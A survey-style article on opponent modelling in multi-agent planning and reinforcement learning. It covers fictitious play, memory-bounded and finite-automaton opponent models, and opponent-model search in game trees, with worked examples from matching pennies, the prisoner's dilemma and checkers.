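# Opponent modelling and opponent-awareness in multi-agent planning and reinforcement learning

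## What a model of another agent is

Opponent modelling is a branch of artificial intelligence and game theory that studies how to predict what other decision-makers, or *agents*, will do in order to choose one's own actions better. Agents can be poker programs, soccer robots, self-driving cars or people. Game theorists were working on the idea in 1951 as a way to compute solutions to games. It has since spread to tutoring software that tracks a student's misconceptions, dialogue systems that infer what a user wants, and cars that have to anticipate other drivers.

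The word "opponent" misleads newcomers because it often refers to a partner. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the term to early research on competitive games such as chess. Researchers kept it when they moved on to teams and traffic, and they had little reason to drop it, because many methods use only another agent's observed actions and run the same way whether the two agents' goals agree or clash. Methods that infer intentions are more sensitive to this difference, since the same action can mean different things coming from a friend and from a rival. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, follow the common usage, in which "opponent" means any other agent, cooperative or not. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, use it only for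 adversaries. Some newer work prefers "co-player", as in Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*.

### One agent, then two

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) gives an example of an agent acting alone, a Mars rover that must bring its samples back to base. The rover can drive straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (a reward of +10) or falling and being destroyed (−10). Or it can take a longer route past two sites, with a reward of −1 at each site and some risk of getting stuck. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as "always take the slope". The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow. The slope has an expected return of 0 and the long route one of more than 4. The long route stays better because nothing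 on Mars reacts to the rover's choice. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent finds a policy with a high expected return by trial and error, from the rewards alone.

Some interactions have no fixed end, and their rewards could add up to infinity. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of −1 at every step then adds up to −1/(1 − γ), which is −25 when γ is 0.96. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops after any given step.

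Now add another agent. In *matching pennies*, two players each show a coin at the same moment. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose the column player shows heads with probability p. The row player earns 2p − 1 per round on average by showing heads, and 1 − 2p by showing tails. Heads earns 0.2 a round if p is 0.6 but loses 0.2 a round if p is 0.4, which makes tails the better choice. The policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy is the *best response* to it, and in this game the row player can't work it out without some estimate of p.

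At p = 0.5 every policy earns the row player 0 on average. If both players show each side half the time, neither can gain by switching. They are then in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, and it is the only one in matching pennies. No opponent can exploit a player who sticks to it, but that player also earns nothing from an opponent who favours heads, and so gives up the 0.2 a round that a best response would earn. Chess programmers faced the same trade-off. Their standard method assumed a flawless opponent, and Albrecht and Stone describe how researchers came to see that real players have biases and limited foresight that a program could exploit.

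### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) use in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the game looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gets 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best response to either move, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would be better off cooperating, at −1 each. In a single round, a model of the other player doesn't help a player choose, because even a perfect prediction leaves the best move unchanged.

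Repetition changes this. In a *repeated game* the same players face the same payoffs round after round, and their policies can depend on what happened before. The best-known policy for the *iterated* (that is, repeated) prisoner's dilemma is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and from then on copies whatever the other player did last. It won the tournaments of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Here is what three simple policies earn in total against three opponents when γ is 0.96:

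| Own policy | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −25 | −75 | −25 |
| Always defect | 0 | −50 | −48 |
| Alternate, defecting first | −12.2 | −62.2 | −36.7 |

Constant defection is the best response to both of the unconditional opponents. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation is best, because a defection gains one point now and brings punishment in the next round. (The algebra gives the same answer for any γ above one half. A player who cares less than that about the future does better to defect.)

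Equilibrium theory does not settle the matter either, because the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Two players who always defect are in one, at −2 each per round, and two tit-for-tat players are in another, at −1. So an agent has to find out which strategy its opponent is using, and this can require a risky test. A player who has only ever cooperated cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from an unconditional cooperator without defecting, since both have cooperated every time. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation loses only about 0.9 points against tit-for-tat, but against an opponent that never forgives, it ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

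In matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, the agents face the same choice every round. A *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, adds a state that changes as the agents act. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two robots collecting items on a grid, where the state records the robots' positions and the remaining items. One item is too heavy for either robot to lift alone. Walking over to it is useful only if the other robot is coming too, so the best response again depends on the other's policy, now over several moves. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state. In many settings, such as poker, the agents see only part of the state.

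### From history to prediction

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the agent. The prediction might be the agent's next action, its current goal, or its class of behaviour, such as "aggressive" or "defensive".

Two models with different inputs can both describe an opponent's past moves accurately and still lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose an agent has played eight rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, choosing C C D C D D C C (C for cooperate, D for defect), while its opponent chose C C C D C D D C. A model based only on how often the opponent cooperated predicts cooperation with probability 5/8, whatever the agent does, and the best response to that prediction is to always defect. A second model uses the agent's previous move to predict the opponent's next one. Over the agent's first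 seven moves, the opponent cooperated after all four cooperative moves and defected after all three defections. This pattern is tit-for-tat, and the best response to it is to cooperate.

A model that uses too little of the history of play makes unreliable predictions, but using more slows learning because the same evidence is spread over more cases. The prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes per round, so a model that uses the last three rounds has 64 separate cases to learn. The modeller usually doesn't know in advance which parts of the past the opponent responds to.

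Both of these models are *explicit*, meaning that they produce a prediction that a person can read and any planning method can use. Agents can also hold information about an opponent *implicitly*, inside their own policies or value estimates. For example, an agent with two ready-made policies, tit-for-tat and constant defection, might try each for a while and keep the one that earns more. It never predicts what the opponent will do, but which policy it keeps depends on the opponent. Albrecht and Stone count methods like this as implicit modelling, along with neural networks that take in features of the opponent and output values for the agent's own actions. Combining modelling with planning may improve both, but it leaves no separate prediction to inspect or use with a different planner.

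### Opponents that change

Sometimes an agent can do without a model altogether. Write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the agent plays a and the opponent plays b, and π(b | s) for the opponent's policy. From the agent's side, the world moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

If π stays fixed, this sum is fixed too, and the opponent is part of the environment. A matching-pennies opponent who shows heads 60 per cent of the time is equivalent to a slot machine with two levers, one paying +0.2 on average and the other −0.2. Ordinary single-agent learning will find the better lever, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that such learning works against non-learning opponents in general. Even tit-for-tat can be treated as part of the environment. It reacts to the agent, but by a fixed rule, so the state only needs to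 include the agent's own last move.

If the column player also learns, it drops to 40 per cent heads after losing for a while, and the lever that gave an average reward of +0.2 now gives −0.2. The agent's past experience no longer reflects its environment, because the other player's policy has changed. This is called *non-stationarity*. The agent partly causes these changes, since its opponent is adapting to it, and the two can end up cycling through policies as each responds to the other. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known guarantees of convergence cover only restricted cases, some of them limited to games with two agents and two actions each.

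Reacting and learning are hard to separate, because a learning algorithm is itself a rule that turns a history into behaviour. In principle, one could treat a learner as part of the environment too, by including the whole history in the state. But then no state would ever recur, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. In practice, "fixed" means that behaviour depends only on some short summary of the past, and authors differ on how short.

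Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the ways of dealing with opponents whose behaviour changes into five groups, from least to most sophisticated. An algorithm can ignore the problem, forget old data, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about an opponent who is also reasoning. Albrecht and colleagues report that agents which ignore the problem, treating other agents as part of the environment, often perform nearly as well as the most advanced multi-agent methods. Opponent-awareness goes beyond the five groups, because the agent also accounts for its own effect on what the opponent learns.

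### Three questions

Methods that all fit Albrecht and Stone's definition can have very little else in common. Three questions bring out the differences.

A model of another agent might be a table of action probabilities, a probability for each of a finite set of candidate behaviours (called *types*), or a representation of the agent's goal, beliefs or learning process. Some models cover a whole team at once, which matters when its members coordinate.

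*How does the agent infer it?* The agent in the eight-round example counted. Other methods update probabilities by Bayes' rule, or train a neural network on recorded games before the interaction starts. Inference is harder when the agent sees only part of what the opponent does, or when the opponent changes before the agent has gathered enough evidence.

An agent can use its model to play the best response, to choose from a stock of prepared counter-strategies, or to hedge between trusting the model and playing safe in case it is wrong. Nashed and Zilberstein argue that researchers should judge an opponent model by whether it raises the agent's payoff, because that is its purpose and more accurate predictions don't guarantee it. They find that few studies test this. They also warn that exploiting a weakness immediately may not be the best use of knowing about it. Against the opponent who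 shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a player who always shows heads gains 0.2 points a round on average until the opponent notices. The opponent can then show tails every time, and the player loses a full point a round until it changes strategy.

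## Repeated games: learning an opponent from action counts and finite automata

The simplest model of an opponent is a count of how often it has chosen each action. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's policy and plays the best response to it. Brown imagined the players and worked through their rounds on paper, but the procedure also works as a learning rule for real agents. Researchers have recently built versions of it around language models.

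Write C(b) for the number of times the opponent has chosen action b so far. Fictitious play predicts b with probability

P(b) = C(b) / Σ_b′ C(b′),

where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions. The player picks the action with the highest expected payoff under P, sees what the opponent does, adds one to that action's count and repeats. A player can also start with a few imaginary observations, to express a guess about the opponent before the first round. The order of the opponent's moves makes no difference to the prediction, so fictitious play in effect assumes an opponent that draws from the same fixed odds every round.

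### Eight rounds by hand

In matching pennies, the row player wants the coins to match, so it shows the side the column player has shown more often. The column player wants them to differ, so it shows the opposite of the side the row player has shown more often. To avoid a tie at the start, suppose the row player begins with half an imaginary observation of heads and the column player with half an imaginary observation of tails.

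| Round | Row's count of column (H, T) | Column's count of row (H, T) | Row shows | Column shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | H | H | Row |
| 2 | 1.5, 0 | 1, 0.5 | H | T | Column |
| 3 | 1.5, 1 | 2, 0.5 | H | T | Column |
| 4 | 1.5, 2 | 3, 0.5 | T | T | Row |
| 5 | 1.5, 3 | 3, 1.5 | T | T | Row |
| 6 | 1.5, 4 | 3, 2.5 | T | T | Row |
| 7 | 1.5, 5 | 3, 3.5 | T | H | Column |
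| 8 | 2.5, 5 | 3, 4.5 | T | H | Column |

After eight rounds, each player has won four, but the wins come in streaks. Row wins the first round, column the next two, and row the next three, then column wins rounds 7 and 8, the start of a streak of four. The next streaks last five, six and seven rounds. They lengthen because a losing player keeps choosing the same side until the opponent's action counts favour switching, which takes more rounds as the record grows.

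The streaks grow more slowly than the game as a whole. The hundredth streak ends at round 5,050 and makes up only 2 per cent of the rounds played so far. So the share of heads approaches one half, its equilibrium value. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player *zero-sum* game, where each player's gain is the other's loss. However, the moves never become random. Anyone who keeps the same tally can predict a fictitious player's next move, and a column player who did so would win every round.

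### Where the counts settle

Fictitious play also converges when the players have identical interests. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, add the condition that players must break ties at random. Suppose two partners earn 10 for choosing the same side of a corridor and 0 otherwise, and when the action counts are tied, one always picks left and the other always picks right. They choose different sides in round 1, both switch in round 2, and are back to a tie. As this repeats, each sees the other go left half the time, which matches an equilibrium of the game, but neither ever earns anything.

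Lloyd Shapley published a game in 1964 in which the frequencies never settle at all. Each player has three options, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. The row player earns 1 for matching the column player. The column player earns 1 for being one step ahead of the row player (B against A, C against B, A against C), and all other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium both players choose each option a third of the time. Under fictitious play the column player steps ahead, the row player eventually follows, and the chase goes round and round. Each stay at an option lasts about 2.15 times as long as the stay before it, so the latest stay always dominates the record. The share of each option swings between roughly 13 and 59 per cent for ever. (The chase pays better than the equilibrium would. One of the two earns a point in every round, while independent random choices would leave both with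 nothing a third of the time.)

### Counts inside a reinforcement learner

Fictitious players know the payoffs. Claus and Boutilier studied agents that have to discover them, using *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method. For each action a the agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the action's value, and after receiving a reward r it makes the update

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ · (r − Q(a)),

where the learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. An *independent learner* does this for its own actions and ignores its partner. A *joint-action learner* keeps a separate estimate Q(a, b) for every combination of its own action a and the partner's action b. It also keeps fictitious play's counts, and it values its own action at Σ_b P(b) · Q(a, b).

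The extra information helped joint-action learners surprisingly little. In the game where two partners receive 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, both independent and joint-action learners coordinated quickly over 50 interactions, and the joint-action learners did only somewhat better. The difference was small because an independent learner's Q(a) is already an average of what a has earned against the partner's recent behaviour. A joint-action learner has more information but averages it into nearly the same number.

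In a harder test, the *climbing game*, both partners receive the amount in the cell:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a partner who is still exploring at random, a2 and b2 are the only actions that earn more than zero on average, so the agents begin there. The second agent then finds that b1 earns 6 against a2, and the first agent moves to a1 for 7. They stay there because if either agent alone switched to its action for the 11 outcome, it would give them both −30. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner end up in some equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if exploration fades away gradually.

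The climb is also slow because the agents' beliefs count every past action equally. The first agent gains by switching from a2 to a1 only if it thinks its partner will play b1 with probability above 5/6. If the partner has played b2 a thousand times before changing, the first agent's estimate takes five thousand rounds of b1 to reach 5/6. Claus and Boutilier call this the key drawback of their joint-action learners, and their early trials with beliefs based on a limited window of recent rounds looked promising.

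The counts did prove useful in the *penalty game*, where the agents can earn 10 in two different ways or play safe for 2, but lose 10 if they aim for different best outcomes. Ordinary joint-action learners sometimes settled for 2, even though they had estimated that 10 was available. An optimistic version valued each action as if the partner would choose the best match for it, and did badly because the partners kept aiming at different outcomes. The agents reached a best outcome every time when they used the counts to estimate how likely the partner was to match, and weighted their optimism by that probability. A blend of ordinary and optimistic values also reached a best outcome every time, with fewer losses along the way.

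Claus and Boutilier also considered having an agent stuck in the poor equilibrium deliberately repeat an action from a better one, accepting the penalties until the partner's counts of the agent's actions changed and the partner switched too. This is an early form of opponent-awareness. Claus and Boutilier expected the full calculation to be intractable in more complex settings and used their heuristics instead.

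### Giving the counts a memory

A single tally of an opponent's actions misses a rule like tit-for-tat. Keeping a separate tally for each recent history can recover it, but takes more storage and data. Albrecht and Stone note that a model using the last n observations, each with m possible values, needs up to m^n distributions. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so a one-round memory needs 9 tallies, a three-round memory 729 and a five-round memory 59,049.

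Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, show that an opponent whose policy depends only on the last k rounds turns the repeated game into a single-agent problem. The state is the sequence of the last k joint moves. After each round, the newest joint move replaces the oldest, and the opponent's policy determines the transition probabilities. Standard planning methods can then find the best response over the whole future, including moves that give up a little payoff now to gain more later, whereas fictitious play maximises only the expected payoff of the next round.

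Chakraborty and Stone's learner assumes that after any history it has not yet seen, the opponent will make whichever move suits the learner best. This optimism leads it to explore those histories. They tested it in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. One opponent cooperated only if the learner had cooperated in all of the last three rounds, and after about 55 rounds the learner settled on constant cooperation. A more lenient opponent required only one cooperative move in the last three rounds. Within about 10 rounds, the learner was repeating a cycle of two defections and one cooperation, earning 4, 4 and 3.

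Chakraborty and Stone also tested their learner on opponents that learn. In *chicken*, a player who holds firm while the other gives way earns 4, and the other earns 2. The opponents were two algorithms that keep shifting their action probabilities in whatever direction raises their own payoff. The learner modelled them as if their play depended only on the last four rounds, and it earned 4 in every run. Such opponents aren't strictly memory-bounded, since their current probabilities depend on all earlier play, but the four-round window was a good enough approximation for the learner to exploit them.

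To choose the memory length, Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, let the data decide. Their algorithm keeps models of every length at once, from 0 (the plain tally) to one round more than a chosen maximum. For each length k it finds the largest disagreement Δ_k between the predictions of model k and model k + 1. If the opponent uses only k rounds, an extra round of memory adds no information, and any disagreement is noise. The algorithm compares Δ_k with the threshold

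σ_k = √((2/v) · ln(4/ρ)),

where v is the number of visits to the longer history behind the disagreement and ρ is a small error probability. It then picks the shortest length at which the disagreement stays below the threshold, there and at every greater length up to the maximum. If no length qualifies, it plays the policy with the best guaranteed payoff.

With ρ at 0.01, the threshold after ten visits is above 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at first the algorithm stays with the plain tally. The threshold drops to 0.35 after 100 visits and to 0.125 after about 770. Chakraborty and Stone describe an opponent with two actions and a one-round memory, who plays the first action with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7 depending on the last outcome. Any single estimate of that probability is wrong by at least 0.25 for at least one outcome. For 95 per cent confidence when the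 maximum memory is three rounds, their bound requires about 770 visits to each of the four histories, or more than 3,000 rounds.

That is a worst-case figure, but it shows how much more evidence is needed to model a randomising opponent than a deterministic one, whose reply to a history is clear after a single visit. The bound depends on the opponent's true memory, whereas an earlier algorithm needed enough visits to every history of the maximum length. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the true memory were one round and the maximum five, the earlier algorithm would have to cover 1,024 histories instead of 4.

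### Opponents as finite automata

Some simple opponents can't be predicted from a fixed-length window of recent moves, however long. For example, an opponent might ignore your first defection and defect forever after your second. Once the first defection is older than the window, the recent record looks the same as if it had never happened. Three states are enough to describe this opponent: no defections yet, one, and two or more. A *finite automaton* is a description of this kind, with a limited number of states, an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each move the other player can make. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects, and the other player's last move determines which comes next.

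Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, assume that the opponent is a finite automaton and infer it from the opponent's replies to the agent's moves. According to Albrecht and Stone, the algorithm checks after every new move whether the current automaton would have predicted it. If not, the algorithm modifies the automaton, for instance by adding states and transitions, and looks for the smallest one that fits all the moves so far. In the same year, Carmel and Markovitch also added opponent models to game-tree search, with an algorithm called M*.

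The eight-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier illustrates this. The agent played C C D C D D C C and the opponent played C C C D C D D C. A model with a single state that always cooperates fits the first three rounds. The opponent's defection in round 4 contradicts it, so the model needs a second state that defects. The agent had defected for the first time in round 3, so a defection must lead to that state. After round 4, the agent cannot yet tell whether the opponent can return to the first state. In round 5 the opponent cooperates after the agent's cooperation in round 4, so cooperation leads back. In round 7 the opponent defects again after the agent's defection in round 6, so a defection keeps it in the second state. The model is now tit-for-tat, which also fits round 8.

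Given the automaton, the agent can compute its best response by assigning a value V(s) to each of the opponent's states:

V(s) = max_a [u(a, s) + γ · V(next(s, a))],

where u(a, s) is the agent's payoff for playing a in state s, and next(s, a) is the state that follows. With the earlier payoffs and γ at 0.96, tit-for-tat's cooperative state is worth −25 and its defecting state −27, and cooperating is the best move in both. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, offer a shortcut for agents that care about their average payoff. Play against a deterministic automaton eventually repeats itself, so it is enough to compare loops that pass through each state at most once. Tit-for-tat has three of them: constant cooperation at −1 a round, constant defection at −2, and alternation at −1.5.

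*Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) reports that the model-based agent outperformed both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma, and that exploration improved its results significantly. However, the agent assumes that its opponent is deterministic, which is a strong assumption. If an opponent who otherwise always cooperates defects once by mistake, the agent has to add a state to its model to explain the slip. Albrecht and Stone point out that people often make mistakes or randomise on purpose.

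The modeller looks for the smallest automaton that fits the record, because one with a new state for every round fits any record perfectly but is useless for predicting the next move. To find it, the modeller has to decide which moments in the game left the opponent in the same state and merge them. The record rules out some mergers and leaves others open, and each merger can force others, because the same move from the same state must always lead to the same next state. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits the data is *NP-complete*, so no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Approximating the smallest automaton is hard too. The exact problem stays NP-hard even if all the evidence comes from one uninterrupted run, as it does in a single repeated game.

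A computer can try every possible automaton when they have very few states. With two actions per player, there are 5,832 three-state automata and 312.5 million five-state automata, counting duplicates.

More computing power doesn't always help, because some automata take very long to observe. Mor and colleagues describe an opponent that follows a cooperative loop and punishes any departure from it. The learner can end the punishment only by playing one exact sequence of cooperative and defecting moves, which was chosen at random in advance. If that sequence is 20 moves long, there are about a million possibilities. The learner is almost certain to trigger the punishment, because it doesn't know which moves the loop requires and guesses each one wrongly half the time. If the loop has ten states, the learner's chance of completing it without a mistake is under 0.1 per cent.

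Mor and colleagues respond by restricting the opponents to the simplest automata that can sustain a given pair of payoffs, in which all the punishment states are alike. There are fewer than 24·Q³ such automata with Q states (under 24,000 for Q = 10), so a learner can identify the right one in polynomial time. The guarantee depends on the opponent having chosen one of these simple automata.

### Whether to probe

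An agent learns an automaton's transitions only by making the moves that trigger them, which is why unbroken cooperation can't distinguish tit-for-tat from an unconditional cooperator. Nor can it rule out a *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. The agent could defect once, cooperate until the opponent's reaction gives it away, and then play the best response. With the earlier payoffs and γ at 0.96, the totals come to:

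| Opponent | Keep cooperating | Probe once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −25 | −1.0 | +24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | −25 | −25.9 | −0.9 |
| Grim trigger | −25 | −49.9 | −24.9 |

If the three strategies are equally likely, the probe loses about 0.6 points on average, so the agent should not probe. If grim trigger has a 20 per cent chance and the other two have 40 per cent each, the probe gains 4.3 points on average. Whether to probe therefore depends on the agent's beliefs before the game began.

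Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, built an agent that keeps a probability distribution over several automata that fit the opponent's past behaviour. It looks ahead and rates each move by both its long-run payoff and what it would reveal about the opponent. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this method beat other ways of exploring. It can still go wrong if the distribution leaves out the opponent's real strategy or gives it too little weight.

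Chakraborty and Stone's learners lack this caution, and their optimism about unseen histories soon leads them to defect for the first time. The 2010 guarantees exclude opponents like the grim trigger for this reason. In their 2008 paper, Chakraborty and Stone point out that no learner can play optimally against both an unconditional cooperator and a grim trigger unless it can restart the game.

If a learner can't restart a game, the next best option is to meet many opponents from the same population, because a mistake that ruins cooperation with one can teach it how to play the next. Chakraborty and Stone tried this with a learner that spent 20 rounds modelling each new opponent, matched it to the closest model in its memory and used the combined knowledge to play the next 80 rounds. Over 20 opponents, it earned more than the algorithms it was compared with. The population contained no grim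 triggers, however, so the experiment didn't test the case that makes restarts necessary.

### Rational learning

An agent can also hold a distribution over every strategy it considers possible, rather than over a handful of automata. In *rational learning*, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analysed in 1993, each player holds such beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' predictions come to match what actually happens, and that play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof requires each player's beliefs to give some probability to everything that has a positive chance of happening. Beliefs meet this condition if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning some initial weight on the opponent's actual strategy.

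The condition is hard to meet when both players are learning. The Alignment Forum essay *fixed points in mortal population games* describes two negative results. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that in repeated two-player games with uncertain payoffs, rational players fail to learn each other's strategies in all but a negligible set of games. John Nachbar showed, roughly, that if the set of possible strategies is rich enough, the players cannot all predict their opponents correctly and also play best responses to their own predictions. Two players using fictitious play fail the condition simply because each considers only opponents that choose actions with fixed probabilities, while its actual opponent chooses each move based on a count of past actions.

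## Game trees and nested beliefs: planning against an opponent who plans

Chess players choose their moves by looking ahead, and the payoff may be forty moves away rather than at the end of each round, as in a repeated game. To predict such an opponent, a program has to work out what the opponent's search will find.

The usual way to look ahead is *minimax*. A program builds a tree of positions from its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. Because it can rarely search to the end of the game, it scores the positions at the bottom of the tree (the *leaves*) with an *evaluation function*, which might count the pieces left on each side. It then works back up the tree, taking the highest score where it has the move and the lowest where the opponent does. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) point out in *The M\* Algorithm* that such a program plays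 the same way against a novice as against an expert, because it assumes that its opponent judges positions exactly as it does.

### Exploiting a misjudgement

Suppose a program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Both scores in the table measure how good the position is for the program, so the opponent prefers low ones.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Program's score | Opponent's score |
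|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 3 | 3 |
| A | a2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | b1 | 8 | 4 |
| B | b2 | 1 | 5 |

Minimax uses only the program's scores, so it predicts a2 after A and b2 after B, and picks A for a sure 2. But this opponent wrongly prefers b1 to b2, because it scores them 4 and 5 and wants a low score. A program that knows the opponent's evaluation function will therefore play B and get 8. If the model is wrong and the opponent evaluates positions as the program does, B yields only 1. Compared with A, B gains 6 if the model is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so B has the higher expected score when the model has more than a one-in-seven chance of being right.

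*Nosce Hostem* (Donkers, 2003) traces the method to two groups that developed it independently in 1993, Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa and Hiroyuki Iida's group in Maastricht. Iida's group named it *opponent-model search*. *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search* (Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues, 1993) describes the aim as outwitting a fallible opponent by anticipating its errors, even if that means playing moves that minimax would reject.

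Andrew Reibman and Bruce Ballard had tried something similar in 1983. In their model, the opponent usually chose its best move, but had some chance of choosing the second best, a smaller chance of choosing the third best, and so on. Donkers points out that the model ranks the opponent's moves by values that already include the opponent's later mistakes, so the opponent foresees its own errors and makes them anyway.

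### Models inside models

An opponent can also be wrong about the program. Suppose the opponent has two replies. After the first, the program can choose between a quiet exchange worth 2 and a sacrifice worth 8. After the second, every continuation is worth 3. The opponent scores these positions correctly, but it believes that the program undervalues sacrifices and would choose the exchange. It therefore expects to concede 2 after the first reply and 3 after the second, so it picks the first, and the program plays the sacrifice. A program that knew only the opponent's evaluation function would have predicted the second reply, because it would have assumed that the opponent expected the sacrifice.

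To handle such cases, *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) defines the opponent model recursively, as the opponent's evaluation function plus the opponent's model of the player, which can contain a further model of the opponent, and so on. The paper's algorithm, M*, uses this model to simulate the opponent's search. It starts from the innermost player, who has no model of anyone and uses minimax, and works outwards, using each player's predicted choices to determine the next player's. With no model, M* is ordinary minimax, and with one layer it is opponent-model search. Having more layers than moves in the search adds nothing, because each layer predicts choices one move further down the tree.

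The program also has to obtain its model of the opponent, and Carmel and Markovitch's 1994 report describes a learner that infers an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from its past moves. After a few examples, the learned model agreed almost perfectly with a fixed opponent, provided the learner already had every feature of the position that the opponent used. The report also covers models known to be slightly wrong. If the program knows the most its model's scores can differ from the opponent's, it can allow for every reply the opponent might make within that margin. As the margin grows, the search turns back into minimax.

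### Why pruning fails

Minimax programs get much of their strength from *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips parts of the tree that can't affect the decision. In the small tree above, once the program has calculated that A guarantees 2 and that B allows a reply worth 1, it can discard B without looking at the other reply. With 20 moves in every position, a tree six moves deep has 64 million leaves. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning needs to score only 15,999 of them.

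With an opponent model, the same shortcut would miss the reply worth 8. Finding a reply worth 1 no longer means that B is worth at most 1, because the opponent may prefer another reply. The program has to look at every reply to find the one the opponent scores lowest.

Carmel and Markovitch proved that pruning becomes possible again if the two evaluation functions never differ by more than some amount δ, and their *Pruning Algorithms for Multimodel Adversary Search* (1998) develops two algorithms that use this condition. In the example, the opponent's score for the reply worth 1 is at most 1 + δ. Any reply the opponent plays instead must score no higher than that, so it is worth at most 1 + 2δ to the program. If δ is 0.5 or less, B can't be worth more than 2, and the program can drop it. But Donkers shows that under the same bound, a one-layer model can raise the value of the tree by at most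 2δ, so this kind of pruning works best against opponents who offer little to exploit.

Some pruning is still possible without such a bound, because the program can skip branches that the opponent's minimax search would never enter. Even so, Donkers' best-case formula gives 472,000 evaluations for the tree with 20 moves per position and depth six, about 30 times as many as alpha-beta needs. With that many evaluations, an ordinary alpha-beta program could search to depth eight.

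### What the model was worth

Carmel and Markovitch tested a one-layer model in checkers, with a fixed number of evaluations per move. Their program beat ordinary alpha-beta search by a small but statistically significant margin, which shrank as both players had more computing time. Inaccurate models weakened its play. Donkers found the method disappointing even with perfect knowledge of the opponent's evaluation function. In *Lines of Action*, a game in which players try to connect their pieces, it played considerably worse than minimax in most settings.

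Donkers explains that the program's own evaluation function also contains errors. Suppose the program's 8 for b1 is a mistake and the position is really worth 0. The opponent judges it correctly and will play b1. The model correctly predicts this, so the program plays B, expecting 8. Minimax avoids this mistake because it assumes the opponent would never allow a position worth 8. A program that models its opponent tends to steer towards positions it overrates, and an opponent with better judgement will let it reach them.

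To reduce this effect, Donkers spread the prediction over several possible evaluation functions, including the program's own. This version beat minimax in two of three Lines of Action tournaments and narrowly won some matches of *bao*, an East African board game. In bao, the probabilities that best predicted the opponent's moves did not produce the best play, which supports Nashed and Zilberstein's case for judging a model by the payoff it brings.

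A program can also track an opponent's mistakes without modelling their causes. Sen and Arora (1997), in *Learning to take risks*, did this in Connect-4, against a simple program that blocked vertical and horizontal lines but ignored diagonals. Over 400 games, their learner recorded how often the opponent chose a move worse than its best one, how much worse, and at what stage of the game. The worst blunders clustered around move 20, when the board was full enough for diagonals to matter. The learner then chose the move with the highest average score under these frequencies. From 30 test positions, it won faster than a minimax player in 10 and more slowly in 4, with no difference in the other 16. A split of 10 to 4 or better would occur by chance about one time in eleven, so this is only weak evidence of an advantage.

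### Planning with hidden information

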